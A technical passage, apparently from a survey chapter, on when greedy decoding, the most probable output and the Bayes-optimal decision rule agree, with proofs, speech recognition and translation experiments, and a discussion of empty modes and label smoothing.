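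In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used plain voting with eight samples per question. On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points for models that did not write out extended reasoning and 1.1 points for those that did. The reasoning models started with higher accuracy, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

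Althoubi also ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, so the weights stayed the same. Reasoning made wrong answers agree more often, which makes them harder to outvote. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average across five benchmarks, so the agreement could do harm on fewer questions. Weighting the votes by measures of the model's confidence did not significantly improve on plain voting in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

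When a model's most common answer is wrong, a majority vote over more samples is less likely to be correct. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3 and one wrong answer with probability 0.7, a single sample is correct 30% of the time, a vote among three samples 22% and a vote among five 16%. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared votes among 64 samples with single samples from small models. On the hardest subset of the GPQA science questions, voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for another. Average accuracy can still rise if voting helps more on the remaining questions than it hurts on these. Bahuguna tried to predict from a few samples which questions would benefit from voting, but neither the agreement among the answers nor the model's uncertainty about its next tokens identified them.

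## When do greedy decoding and the reward-optimal rule agree?

In the sequence examples where greedy decoding or the mode lost reward, no single output had more than half of the probability. If one output does have more than half, and the cost of a mistake behaves like a distance, greedy decoding, the mode and the Bayes decision rule all return that output. They can also agree without such an output, but the known conditions for this apply to fewer rewards, and some guarantee only that the mode agrees with the Bayes decision rule.

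### When one output has most of the probability

A cost $d(a,b)$ is a metric if it is symmetric, is zero only when $a=b$, and obeys the triangle inequality, $d(a,c)\le d(a,b)+d(b,c)$. Exact match (a cost of 1 for any mistake), the share of wrong symbols, edit distance and absolute error are all metrics. Schlüter, Scharrenbach and colleagues (2005) proved in *Bayes risk minimization using metric loss functions* that an output with probability above 1/2 has the lowest expected cost under every metric.

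The proof is short. Let $y^*$ be the output with probability $p^*$, let $z$ be any rival, and let $R$ be the expected cost. Then

$$R(z)-R(y^*)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\big[d(z,y)-d(y^*,y)\big].$$

If the correct answer is $y^*$, the bracket equals $d(z,y^*)$. For every other answer, the triangle inequality gives $d(y^*,y)\le d(y^*,z)+d(z,y)$, so the bracket is at least $-d(z,y^*)$. Weighting these two cases by $p^*$ and $1-p^*$ gives

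$$R(z)-R(y^*)\;\ge\;(2p^*-1)\,d(z,y^*).$$

The right-hand side is nonnegative when $p^*\ge\tfrac12$. For example, if an output has probability 0.6, any output three edits away from it has at least 0.6 more errors on average.

Greedy decoding finds this output without search. Each prefix of $y^*$ is at least as probable as $y^*$ itself, so its probability exceeds 1/2. The conditional probability of the next token is the longer prefix's probability divided by the shorter one's, so it also exceeds 1/2 and every other token is less probable. Dembczyński and colleagues state the result for a mode with probability of at least 0.5, but at exactly 0.5 greedy decoding also needs ties to be broken in favor of $y^*$, as in their worst-case distribution.

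When the mode's probability $p^*$ is just below one half, the mode is still close to optimal, but greedy decoding can be far from it. By the same inequality, the mode's expected reward falls short of any other sequence's by at most $(1-2p^*)$ times the distance between them. The two-symbol example reaches this limit. Its mode, 00, has probability 0.40 and lies half the maximum distance from 10, so the limit is $0.2\times0.5=0.10$, and the actual regret is $0.64-0.54=0.10$. No such limit applies to greedy decoding, which loses about 0.80 in per-symbol reward in the worst-case distribution with ten symbols as soon as the mode's probability drops slightly below one half.

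The theorem also gives a test that takes little computation. If the product of the next-token probabilities along the greedy output is above 1/2, that output minimizes expected loss under the model's distribution for every loss function that is a metric. If the product is lower, the test is inconclusive.

The guarantee applies to the model's distribution $q$, so an overconfident model can pass the test with a wrong answer. If the model gives its output a probability of 0.7, the guarantee carries over to the true distribution when the output's true probability is at least 0.5.

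The majority must also belong to one complete output. In the earlier example with eight reasoning paths, answer B has a total probability of 0.7, so it is the best answer under any metric between answers. But if each path starts with a different token, greedy decoding follows the most probable path and returns its answer, A.

### Costs that break the guarantee

The theorem's conclusion can fail when the loss is not symmetric. In the earlier medical example, the loss was 10 for a missed disease and 1 for a false alarm. The patient was healthy with probability 0.8, but treatment had the lower expected loss, so the most probable output was the wrong choice.

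The proof fails here because it treats the cost of answering $z$ when $y^*$ is correct as equal to the cost of answering $y^*$ when $z$ is correct. If we keep these costs separate, with the output written first and the correct answer second, the condition becomes

$$p^*\,d(z,y^*)\;\ge\;(1-p^*)\,d(y^*,z)$$

for every rival $z$. "Healthy" is then the best output if its probability is at least 10/11. The condition is the threshold rule for unequal penalties, extended to any number of outputs as long as the triangle inequality still holds.

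Squared error is symmetric but violates the triangle inequality. If the correct number is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, the expected squared error is 40 for the answer 0 and 24 for the answer 4. Under absolute error, which is a metric, 0 is the best answer.

The F-measure for sets has the same problem. Suppose the correct set of labels is {1} with probability 0.55 and {2} with probability 0.45. Predicting {1} gives an expected F-measure of 0.55, but predicting {1, 2} gives 2/3 whichever set is correct. The similar Jaccard reward is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It gives {1, 2} a value of 1/2, so {1} is best, with an expected reward of 0.55. One minus the Jaccard reward is a metric, so the theorem guarantees that a majority output is optimal for this reward.

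### Agreement without a majority

In a deterministic task, each input has exactly one correct output. A perfect model gives that output probability 1, so greedy decoding returns it. Greedy decoding is therefore optimal under any reward that is highest for the correct output, whether or not the cost is a metric. Copying a string is such a task. Solving an equation is deterministic only if the output is the solution alone, since the working can take many forms.

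Greedy decoding is also optimal for exact match and per-symbol reward when the symbols are independent given the input. The probability of an output is then a product of one factor per position, so choosing the largest factor at each position gives the greedy output, the mode and the position-wise best output. This holds even when the mode is improbable. With 100 independent symbols, each having a most likely value with probability 0.9, the mode has a probability of about 0.00003, but no other output has a higher expected value of either reward.

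Even when labels are independent, greedy decoding is not guaranteed to be optimal for other metrics. Suppose an item has five possible labels, each present independently with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding returns the empty set, which has a Jaccard reward of 1 if no labels are present and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is $0.6^5\approx0.08$. Outputting all five labels gives a reward of one fifth for each label present, or 0.4 on average.

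A further condition counts the outputs close to the mode. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney (2010), in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors*, give it for metrics that take whole-number values, such as the number of wrong words. Let $N$ be the total probability of all outputs exactly one error away from the mode $y^*$, and let $n$ be the largest probability among them. The mode is optimal if

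$$2p^*+N-n\;\ge\;1.$$

A rival one error away from the mode makes one more error than the mode when the mode is correct, and one fewer when the rival is correct. When another of the mode's close neighbours is correct, the rival cannot do better than the mode, because any two different outputs are at least one error apart. In the remaining cases, which have total probability $1-p^*-N$, the rival makes at most one fewer error. Its expected number of errors is therefore higher than the mode's by at least $p^*-n-(1-p^*-N)$, which is non-negative under the condition. For a rival $k\ge2$ errors away, the difference is at least $k(2p^*+N-1)$, which is also non-negative under the condition.

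For example, suppose a sentence has probability 0.40, and five variants, each with a different single-word error, have probability 0.06 each. The left-hand side is $0.80+0.30-0.06=1.04$, so the sentence is optimal however the remaining 0.30 of the probability is distributed.

This condition guarantees that the mode is optimal, but greedy decoding may still fail to find the mode. Suppose a speech recognizer assigns probability 0.42 to "yes thanks", 0.21 to "oh yes thanks", 0.20 to "oh thanks" and 0.17 to "oh dear no". The condition holds, with a left-hand side of 1.04, and "yes thanks" has the lowest expected edit distance, 0.92. But greedy decoding starts with "oh", which has total probability 0.58, and produces "oh yes thanks", whose expected distance is 0.96.

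The failure depends on insertions, which let two neighbours of the mode begin with the same wrong word. If all outputs have the same length and the loss is the number of wrong symbols, only one neighbour can have a given wrong symbol at a given position. The condition then limits the total probability of the outputs that first differ from the mode by having that symbol there to at most $p^*$, so greedy decoding returns the mode, apart from ties.

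Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney also give a simpler test. The mode is optimal if its expected number of errors is at most 1/2. Every wrong output has at least one error, so the probability that the mode is wrong cannot exceed its expected number of errors. The mode therefore has a probability of at least 1/2.

### The speech recognition experiments

Speech recognizers traditionally output the most probable word sequence, but researchers judge them by word error rate, the number of word edits needed to correct the output divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney measured the effect of this mismatch in 2010. For each speech segment, they took up to 10,000 candidate transcripts from an existing recognizer and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1. They compared the most probable candidate with the candidate with the fewest expected word errors,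 and with a transcript built by voting on aligned words.

| Test data | Average words per segment | Segments where a condition guaranteed agreement | Segments where the rules agreed | Word error rate, most probable | Word error rate, fewest expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 16.4 | 81.9% | 95.8% | 3.95% | 3.78% |
| European Parliament, Spanish | 37.2 | 34.4% | 79.4% | 9.63% | 9.49% |
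| European Parliament, English | 39.1 | 20.0% | 73.5% | 9.77% | 9.67% |

The two rules agreed much more often than the conditions guaranteed. On the English parliamentary speeches, most of the segments where they agreed met none of the conditions.

All of the improvement came from segments where the rules disagreed. These were only 4.2% of segments in the Wall Street Journal data, but the word error rate on them fell from 16.6% to 13.2%. In the English parliamentary data, the rules disagreed on 26.6% of segments, but the error rate on those fell only from 12.9% to 12.6%. Frequent disagreement therefore did not produce a large difference in error rate. When many similar transcripts have almost the same expected number of errors, choosing a different one changes little. Errors in the recognizer's probabilities may also have reduced the gain.

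A simple estimate combines the effects of segment length and error rate. If each of $M$ words is wrong with probability $r$, independently of the others, the whole transcript is correct with probability $(1-r)^M$. This falls to 1/2 at

$$r=1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^{1/M}.$$

Schlüter and colleagues expect the choice of rule to matter noticeably only when the word error rate exceeds this value. For the Wall Street Journal segments, the threshold is about 4.1%, close to the measured error rate of 3.95%. For the English parliamentary segments, it is about 1.8%, far below the measured 9.77%. The test based on half an expected error gives a stricter threshold, $1/(2M)$, which is about 28% lower for long segments.

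Errors in real speech often come in clusters, for example when a speaker mumbles. For a given error rate, clustering leaves more segments entirely correct than the formula assumes, so the two rules can still agree above the threshold. Even so, the error rate at which the formula satisfies the majority condition falls quickly with length, from 13% for five words to 0.7% for 100 words and 0.07% for 1,000 words. Schlüter and colleagues see this as support for cutting speech into shorter segments and deciding on each separately.

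*Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* (2012) extends the analysis with simulated string-recognition problems and likewise finds that considerable improvements are likely only when the initial error rate is high. It also notes that testing its conditions takes time proportional to the number of possible outputs. A direct search for the lowest expected cost compares every pair of outputs, so its time grows with the square of that number. In the 2005 experiments, nearly two thirds of the test utterances met the conditions, so the recognizer could skip the direct search for them.

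These small gains come from older recognizers. In *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), a sample-based rule lowered the word error rate of the largest Whisper model tested from 3.6% to 3.0%.

### Tasks with one good answer and tasks with many

A speech recognizer's error rate reflects how hard the audio is to hear, but usually only one transcript is correct. When a task has several correct outputs, even a perfect model has to divide its probability among them. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compares translation with grammar correction, using the same network design for both.

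They measured a task's uncertainty as the average edit distance between pairs of human reference answers to the same input, divided by the answers' average length. For example, if two ten-word translations are four edits apart, the uncertainty is 0.4. At every sentence length they examined, uncertainty was higher for English–German translation than for grammar correction, where an ungrammatical sentence usually has only a few natural repairs.

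The models' distributions differed in the same way. The grammar model's most probable output had an average probability of 40%, and its ten most probable outputs together held more than half of the probability for about 75% of the sentences in one test set. The translation model's 1,000 most probable outputs together reached half of the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences.

In translation, quality peaked with a beam of four and then dropped sharply as wider beams found more probable outputs. In grammar correction, quality rose until the beam was about ten wide and then stayed level. Even a beam of 500 missed the most probable translation for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair, while every beam wider than ten found the most probable correction. An exact search that examined at most 1,000 partial outputs found the most probable output for about half of the translations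 and nearly all of the corrections.

An average of 40% means that many grammar corrections fall short of the majority condition, yet a more thorough search for the mode did not lower the score. This may be because the other probable corrections differ from the mode by only a word or two, as in the condition on close neighbours. However, Stahlberg and colleagues did not compute the Bayes decision rule, so another output might still have had a higher expected reward.

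The two tasks also differ in ways other than uncertainty. For example, a corrected sentence is mostly a copy of its input. Comparisons within each task avoid this problem and show the same pattern, though with varying strength. Sentences with more varied human answers had less of their probability in the 100 best outputs, with rank correlations of $-0.23$ and $-0.51$ on the two grammar test sets and $-0.53$ in translation. Variation in human answers correlated more weakly with greedy decoding's failure to find the mode, between 0.18 and 0.24.

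### Evidence from recent language models

Tomov and colleagues found gains that fit this pattern. They tested four Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models on questions with several correct answers, and the gains were largest when the responses varied most. When the responses varied little, beam search and the Bayes decision rule gave nearly the same output.

Different decoding rules can get almost the same reward on an uncertain task, such as translation from Finnish to English. For all four models, greedy decoding and the approximate Bayes rule scored within 0.001 of each other on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. The approximate Bayes rule chose the sampled translation closest in meaning to the average of 20 samples, so it did not maximize COMET itself. Another rule might have scored higher, but many differences in wording probably have little effect on the score.

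For news summaries, by contrast, Tomov and colleagues improved on greedy decoding by converting each sampled summary into a list of relations, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and keeping those that appeared in at least half of the samples. For Gemma 3 12B, this reduced the average number of missing or extra relations from 2.02 under greedy decoding to 1.60. The reward here depends on which facts a summary includes, and good summaries of the same article can include different ones.

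Training after the likelihood stage also makes outputs more predictable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a model's branching factor, the exponential of its average entropy per token. A model with a branching factor of 3 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. Across the tasks and models they tested, tuning a model to follow instructions and human preferences usually reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an output, it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

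Yang and colleagues then tested how sampling settings affect accuracy on science and mathematics questions. They compared unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 1 with their default, which used a temperature of 0.6 and a cut-off that removes improbable tokens.

| Model | Accuracy with default settings | Accuracy with unrestricted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% |
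| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% |

One study concludes that tuned models are insensitive to decoding settings, with relative losses typically below 10%. This fits the larger model well, but the smaller tuned model lost about 20% of its accuracy. The experiment included neither greedy decoding nor a Bayes rule, so it shows only that the sampling method matters less when the distribution is concentrated.

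A model can concentrate its probability at each token without giving any complete output a majority. With a branching factor of 1.2, a ten-token answer is as uncertain as a choice among about six equally likely outputs. For a 100-token answer, the equivalent number is about 83 million. A short answer may therefore pass the majority test, but a long one rarely will unless the model is almost certain of every token. Tuning can also concentrate the probability on a wrong output, and then the decoding rules agree but the reward is still low.

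In open-ended conversation, the good responses may form several separate groups. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* gives the example of replying to praise for a proposed mountain retreat with a statement, a question, a request or an offer. The study built 3,000 sets of candidate responses that varied in purpose, emotion or format, and applied the Bayes rule to them with two common measures of text similarity as the reward. The chosen response was also the best one within its own group in 36% of cases with one measure and 48% with the other.

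In one customer-service example, the prompt asked for either repair steps or a warranty email. The rule chose a response that violated this instruction by mixing the two, because the mixture resembled both kinds of response and so had the highest average similarity.

### Which rule is optimal

The table lists which rules are guaranteed to be optimal when the model's probabilities are correct, ignoring ties. "Neither" means both can fail, though they may succeed on a particular distribution.

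| Distribution | Reward or cost | Guaranteed optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution over single labels | Accuracy | Both |
| One output has probability above 1/2 | Any metric cost | Both |
| One output has probability above 1/2 | F-measure, squared error or unequal penalties | Neither |
| Symbols independent given the input | Exact match or per-symbol reward | Both |
| No majority, but enough probability one error from the mode | Edit distance | Mode |
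| No majority, dependent symbols | Exact match | Mode |
| No majority, dependent symbols | Per-symbol reward | Neither |
| No majority, dependent symbols | First symbol only | Greedy decoding |

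## In trained models, is the failure in the model or in the decoding rule?

The guarantees so far assume correct probabilities, but a trained model's probabilities are only approximate. A bad output can therefore come from errors in the model, from a decoding rule that seeks the wrong output, or from a search that fails to find the output the rule seeks. Translation experiments from 2019 onwards led researchers to dispute which of these was responsible, because the outputs to which models assigned the highest probability were often among the worst.

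### Splitting the regret

Let $y_p$ be the output with the highest expected reward under the true distribution $p$, and $y_q$ the one with the highest expected reward under the model's distribution $q$. Let $m$ be the output that the decoder aims for and $\hat y$ the one it returns. If we treat greedy decoding and beam search as approximate searches for the mode, $m$ is the mode of $q$. With all values computed under $p$, the regret is

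$$V(y_p)-V(\hat y)=\underbrace{V(y_p)-V(y_q)}_{\text{model loss}}+\underbrace{V(y_q)-V(m)}_{\text{rule loss}}+\underbrace{V(m)-V(\hat y)}_{\text{search loss}}.$$

Model loss cannot be negative, because $y_p$ is the best output under $p$, but rule loss and search loss can be. For example, a search that misses its target may find a better output.

In the two-symbol example, the model was perfect, so model loss was zero. Under per-symbol reward, aiming for the mode lost $0.64-0.54=0.10$, and greedy decoding lost another $0.54-0.46=0.08$ by failing to find the mode.

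Translation researchers divide the errors differently. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines a search error as the decoder missing the most probable translation, and a model error as the model giving a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. By this definition, even a model that matches the true distribution exactly can make model errors. In the two-symbol example, the true distribution gives 00 a higher probability than 10, although 10 has the higher expected per-symbol reward.

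### How much wrong probabilities can cost

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total variation distance limits the model loss:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_y|p(y\mid x)-q(y\mid x)|.$$

This is the total probability that would have to move to turn $q$ into $p$. Write $V_p(a)$ and $V_q(a)$ for the expected reward of output $a$ under each distribution. Their difference is $\sum_y (p-q)\,r(a,y)$. The positive values of $p-q$ add up to TV and the negative ones to $-$TV, and the reward multiplies each by at most 1, so $V_p(a)$ and $V_q(a)$ differ by at most TV. Therefore

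$$V_p(y_p)\;\le\;V_q(y_p)+\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;V_q(y_q)+\mathrm{TV}\;\le\;V_p(y_q)+2\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

The middle step holds because $y_q$ is the best output under $q$. Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$\text{model loss}\;\le\;2\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

With two classes and 0-1 reward, this is the earlier bound for binary classifiers.

The guarantee is nearly useless for long outputs, because the KL divergence of a sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. If a model's divergence is 0.01 nats (natural-log units) per token, a 100-token output has a divergence of 1. The bound is then $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, which is uninformative because no rule can lose more than 1. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require a divergence of 0.00005 nats per token, 200 times smaller.

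How much such small errors matter depends on the reward. Suppose the data are 100 fair coin flips and the model gives heads a probability of 0.57 on each flip, an error of about 0.01 nats per flip. If the task is to guess whether there will be at least 54 heads, the model assigns yes a probability of 0.76. The true probability is 0.24, so guessing yes is right about 0.52 less often than guessing no. But if the task is to guess the flips themselves, under exact-match or per-symbol reward, all sequences have the same expected reward, so the error doesn't reduce it.

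*The Coverage Principle* (2025) likewise notes that cross-entropy, the average negative log-likelihood, can be a poor predictor of a model's later performance. It instead proposes coverage, the probability the model gives to high-quality responses, which avoids cross-entropy's spurious dependence on length.

### Exact search in translation models

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find a translation model's most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Their search starts from the result of beam search, explores other translations one branch at a time, and drops any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

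The mode was the empty translation, just an end marker, for 51.8% of all sentences and for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens. The exact modes scored 2.1 on BLEU, which rates translations from 0 to 100 by how much their words and phrases overlap with a human translation. Greedy decoding missed the mode for 73.6% of the sentences and scored 29.3, while beam search with a beam of ten missed it for 57.7% and scored 30.3. In a larger model, the mode was empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

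Huang and Yuan's 2023 paper reports a similar pattern on another English–German test, WMT'14. They used a model with 60 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The last column of the table shows the average base-10 logarithm of the probability the model gave to each output, so a difference of 2 means a factor of 100 in probability.

| Output | BLEU | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
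| Empty translation | 0.0 | −4.3 |
| Sampling | 5.4 | −62.2 |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6 | −6.3 |
| Beam of 16 | 27.1 | −5.6 |
| Beam of 1,024 | 8.6 | −4.2 |
| Human translation | 42.5 | −18.4 |

Widening the beam from 16 to 1,024 found more probable translations but cut the score by more than two thirds. The empty translation was typically about 100 times as probable as the greedy one.

Much of the problem with the modes was their length. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the modes were still far too short. But the most probable translations of exactly the same length as the human ones scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search with a beam of ten. They could run this exact-length search on only 48.3% of the test sentences, and a real system would not know the right length in advance.

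### Why greedy decoding beats the mode

An empty translation needs only one token, while the probability of a real translation is a product of many factors below 1. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) gives typical figures for German–English. The model gave the empty translation a log-probability of $-8.94$ (in natural logarithms) and each token of the human translation $-0.40$ on average. At that average, a 20-token human translation has a log-probability of $-8.0$, higher than the empty translation's, but a 25-token one has $-10.0$, which is lower.

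Greedy decoding never makes this comparison. At the first position, it compares the end marker, which has a probability of about 0.0001, only with other single tokens. Each first word has the combined probability of all the translations that start with it, and thousands of good translations together outweigh the one empty translation. This pooling made greedy decoding miss a good mode in the earlier examples, but here it helps greedy decoding avoid a bad one, and the search loss is strongly negative.

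A tiny error in the model can create the bad mode. Suppose the model is perfect except that it moves 0.0001 of the probability from real translations to the empty one. The total variation distance between the model and the true distribution is 0.0001, so the model's own Bayes rule loses at most 0.0002 in expected reward, for any reward between 0 and 1. Sampling returns the empty translation once in 10,000 times on average. But if every real translation has a probability below 0.0001, a search for the mode returns the empty translation every time.

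Under exact match, choosing the empty translation would lose at most about 0.0001 in expected reward, because the best real translation has no more probability than that. Under a reward that gives partial credit for similar translations, the same choice can lose almost all of the achievable reward. The error is in the model, but decoding for the mode makes a rare output the usual one.

### How training distorts the probabilities

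Shi and colleagues removed all empty translations from their training data, so the probability their models assign to an empty output must come from the models or their training. They traced it to two causes.

One is label smoothing, a common technique for preventing overconfidence. It lowers the target probability of the observed token from 1 to, say, 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 equally among the rest of the vocabulary. This makes every token of a good translation less probable, and the reductions multiply across tokens. In the German–English model, smoothing lowered the average log-probability of a token in the human translation from $-0.40$ to $-0.51$. A 20-token translation then had a log-probability of $-10.2$, below the $-9.41$ of the empty one. With a beam of 512, smoothing raised the share of empty outputs from 43.0% to 52.5%.

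*Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) also found that label smoothing usually increases how often the empty string is more probable than the beam-search output. But smoothing is not the only cause of bad modes, since Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar's 2022 translation models were trained without it and their quality still dropped as the beam widened.

The other cause is that sentences of all lengths end with the same marker. The model learns that this marker is common and that its position varies, so it assigns the marker some probability at position one, where it never occurred in training. When Shi and colleagues used a different end marker for each sentence length, the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5% for German–English and to 2.0% for English–German. The outputs were still too short, at 74% and 86% of the length of the human translations.

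Huang and Yuan's model used label smoothing of 0.1, which also complicates their results. If such a model fits its smoothed targets, about a tenth of the probability at each step is spread over the whole vocabulary. The chance that none of 25 sampled tokens comes from that tenth is then only about 7% ($0.9^{25}\approx0.07$). The very low BLEU score for sampling may therefore be due more to smoothing than to likelihood training.

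Their table also contains evidence that the model is faulty, and this evidence does not depend on the mode or on BLEU. If $q$ equalled $p$, model samples and human translations would have the same average log-probability, because both would be drawn from the same distribution. The samples averaged $-62.2$ and the human translations $-18.4$, a difference far too large for $q$ to be close to $p$. Smoothing would contribute to this difference, since each token drawn from the evenly spread part of the distribution has a probability of only a few in a million.

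### Is the mode the wrong target?

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) defend likelihood training and blame the decoding rule. They argue that a translation model spreads its probability over so many translations that the mode is essentially arbitrary, and that researchers should judge the model by its whole distribution.

They trained translation models without label smoothing between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions. On sentences held out from the training data, they compared the lengths, word frequencies and word order of samples, beam-search outputs and human translations. The samples mostly resembled the human translations, while the beam-search outputs differed more and were usually shorter.

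For the German–English and English–German test sets, 1,000 samples covered on average only 7% to 9% of the probability. The beam-search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the sentences. The empty translation appeared at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of the sentences, depending on the language pair. When it did appear, it came up only about 1.2 times in 1,000 samples. A rule that chose the sample most similar to the others scored about as well as beam search overall.

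The evidence supports their claim that a bad mode does not imply a bad distribution, but a low probability does not by itself make the mode a bad choice. In the earlier example with 100 independent symbols, the mode had a probability of about 0.00003 and was still optimal for both exact match and per-symbol reward. Whether the mode is a good choice depends on whether it resembles the other probable outputs, and an empty translation resembles none of them. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on using pretrained language models, accepts that one should judge the whole distribution, but examines what makes modes bad and whether searching for probable outputs can still be useful.

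The comparison of text statistics can also miss an empty mode, because average length and word frequencies would hardly change if a model gave the empty translation a probability of 0.0001 instead of zero.

### Would better probabilities make the mode right?

By contrast, Huang and Yuan argue that the mode would be optimal for translation if the model's probabilities were accurate, so a bad mode can only come from inaccurate ones. They support this with three cases in their appendix.

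In the simplest case, the reward is exact match, and the mode is optimal by definition. But translation is not scored by exact match. Aboulalaâ calls maximizing probability the wrong objective for text, because exact match gives all wrong outputs the same score.

The mode of a perfect model is also optimal when each input has only one correct output, as in the deterministic tasks discussed earlier. Huang and Yuan apply this to WMT'14, which has one human translation per sentence. But a sentence with one recorded translation can have other correct translations. They give a figure of 42.5 BLEU for human translation, not 100, so human translators do not all choose the same words.

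The remaining case allows many wordings with the same meaning. Here they replace the average similarity to the possible answers with the highest similarity to any of them:

$$U(x,a)=\max_{y:\,p(y\mid x)>0}\;\mathrm{sim}(a,y).$$

Any output that can occur in the data then earns the maximum, including the mode. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the change of reward. The original label-matching reward averages over answers according to their probability, whereas the new one ignores how probable they are. With a perfect model, sampling and greedy decoding never produce an output of probability zero, so they would also be optimal under the new reward, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the mode.

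They are right that their model's probabilities were wrong, since its training data contained no empty translations. But they also claim that, in general, only wrong probabilities can make the mode a bad choice. The two-symbol example shows that this does not hold for rewards with partial credit.

To explain why greedy decoding works well anyway, Huang and Yuan propose interpreting the model's raw scores for the next token as utilities, of which greedy decoding depends only on the order. They show that likelihood training nearly follows the gradient of another objective, which raises the score of the observed token relative to the average score of tokens drawn from the model. The two gradients differ by a covariance term. When they varied the weight of this term from $-2$ to $2$, where 1 corresponds to ordinary likelihood training, the final results of greedy decoding hardly changed.

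For a single choice with unrestricted scores, they prove that at the optimum of this objective, the highest-scoring option that occurs in the data scores more than 1 point above every option that never occurs. Greedy decoding then avoids impossible options, but it would also avoid them with a perfect probability model, which gives them zero probability. The theorem also does not determine which possible option is best. In the two-symbol example, greedy decoding returned the possible output with the lowest per-symbol reward.

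Their theory also yields what they call dual probabilities. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, $q_i$ its ordinary probability and $\bar s$ the average score weighted by the ordinary probabilities, the dual probability is proportional to $q_i(1+s_i-\bar s)$, or zero if that expression is negative. A token whose score is more than 1 below the average therefore has dual probability zero.

With dual probabilities, sampling scored 20.0 BLEU instead of 5.4, and beam search with a beam size of 1,024 scored 25.9 instead of 8.6. However, the training that produced the dual probabilities did not use label smoothing, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the formula. The dual probabilities also cannot be the true probabilities, because they were zero for 2,614 of the 2,737 human translations in the test set. A simpler explanation for the gain is that the formula removes improbable tokens,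 much as the cut-offs in common sampling methods do.

### Bad modes without any model error

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that a perfect model can have a terrible mode if the training data contain a little noise. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally likely good abstracts, but each training example has probability $\varepsilon$ of being one of ten equally likely bad texts instead. Each bad text then has probability $\varepsilon/10$, and each good abstract has probability $(1-\varepsilon)/2^{100}$. Each bad text is more probable than any good abstract when $\varepsilon$ exceeds about $8\times10^{-30}$. If there were only 20 good outputs, as for the translation of a very simple sentence, $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed one third.

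Sampling from the perfect model would return a bad text only with probability $\varepsilon$. Other noise has the opposite effect. If every word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake, a sample contains ten mistakes on average, while the mode has none. (The probability of a sample without mistakes is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, not $10^{-100}$ as the paper states.)

This example also shows a weakness in Huang and Yuan's third case. The bad texts occur in the data, so a reward based on the closest possible answer would give them the maximum score.

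Yoshida and colleagues also computed exact modes for language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions as prompts. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the prompts with LLaMA, a base model from 2023. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further on instructions with full answers. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. The prompts that gave the two tuned models empty modes were generally more open-ended.

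Empty modes were also more common when the human answer was long, although the probability of an empty output stayed about the same or fell. This fits the noise explanation, because the probability of any particular good answer falls much faster with length. But nobody knows how often an empty response would follow such a prompt in LLaMA's training data, so the same results could come from model error rather than real noise.

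With the output length fixed, the most probable outputs of a translation model and a story-writing model were nearly always fluent, provided the length was sufficient. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable translation overall was empty, but the most probable 12-token translation was a complete and sensible sentence. This experiment stopped at 12 tokens because exact search for longer outputs required too much computation.

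In *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode* (2024), Eikema argues that no existing explanation of bad modes is complete. A model must assign probabilities in contexts it has never seen, and Eikema concludes that good modes are possible but that we should not expect them.

### Greedy decoding and sampling in recent models

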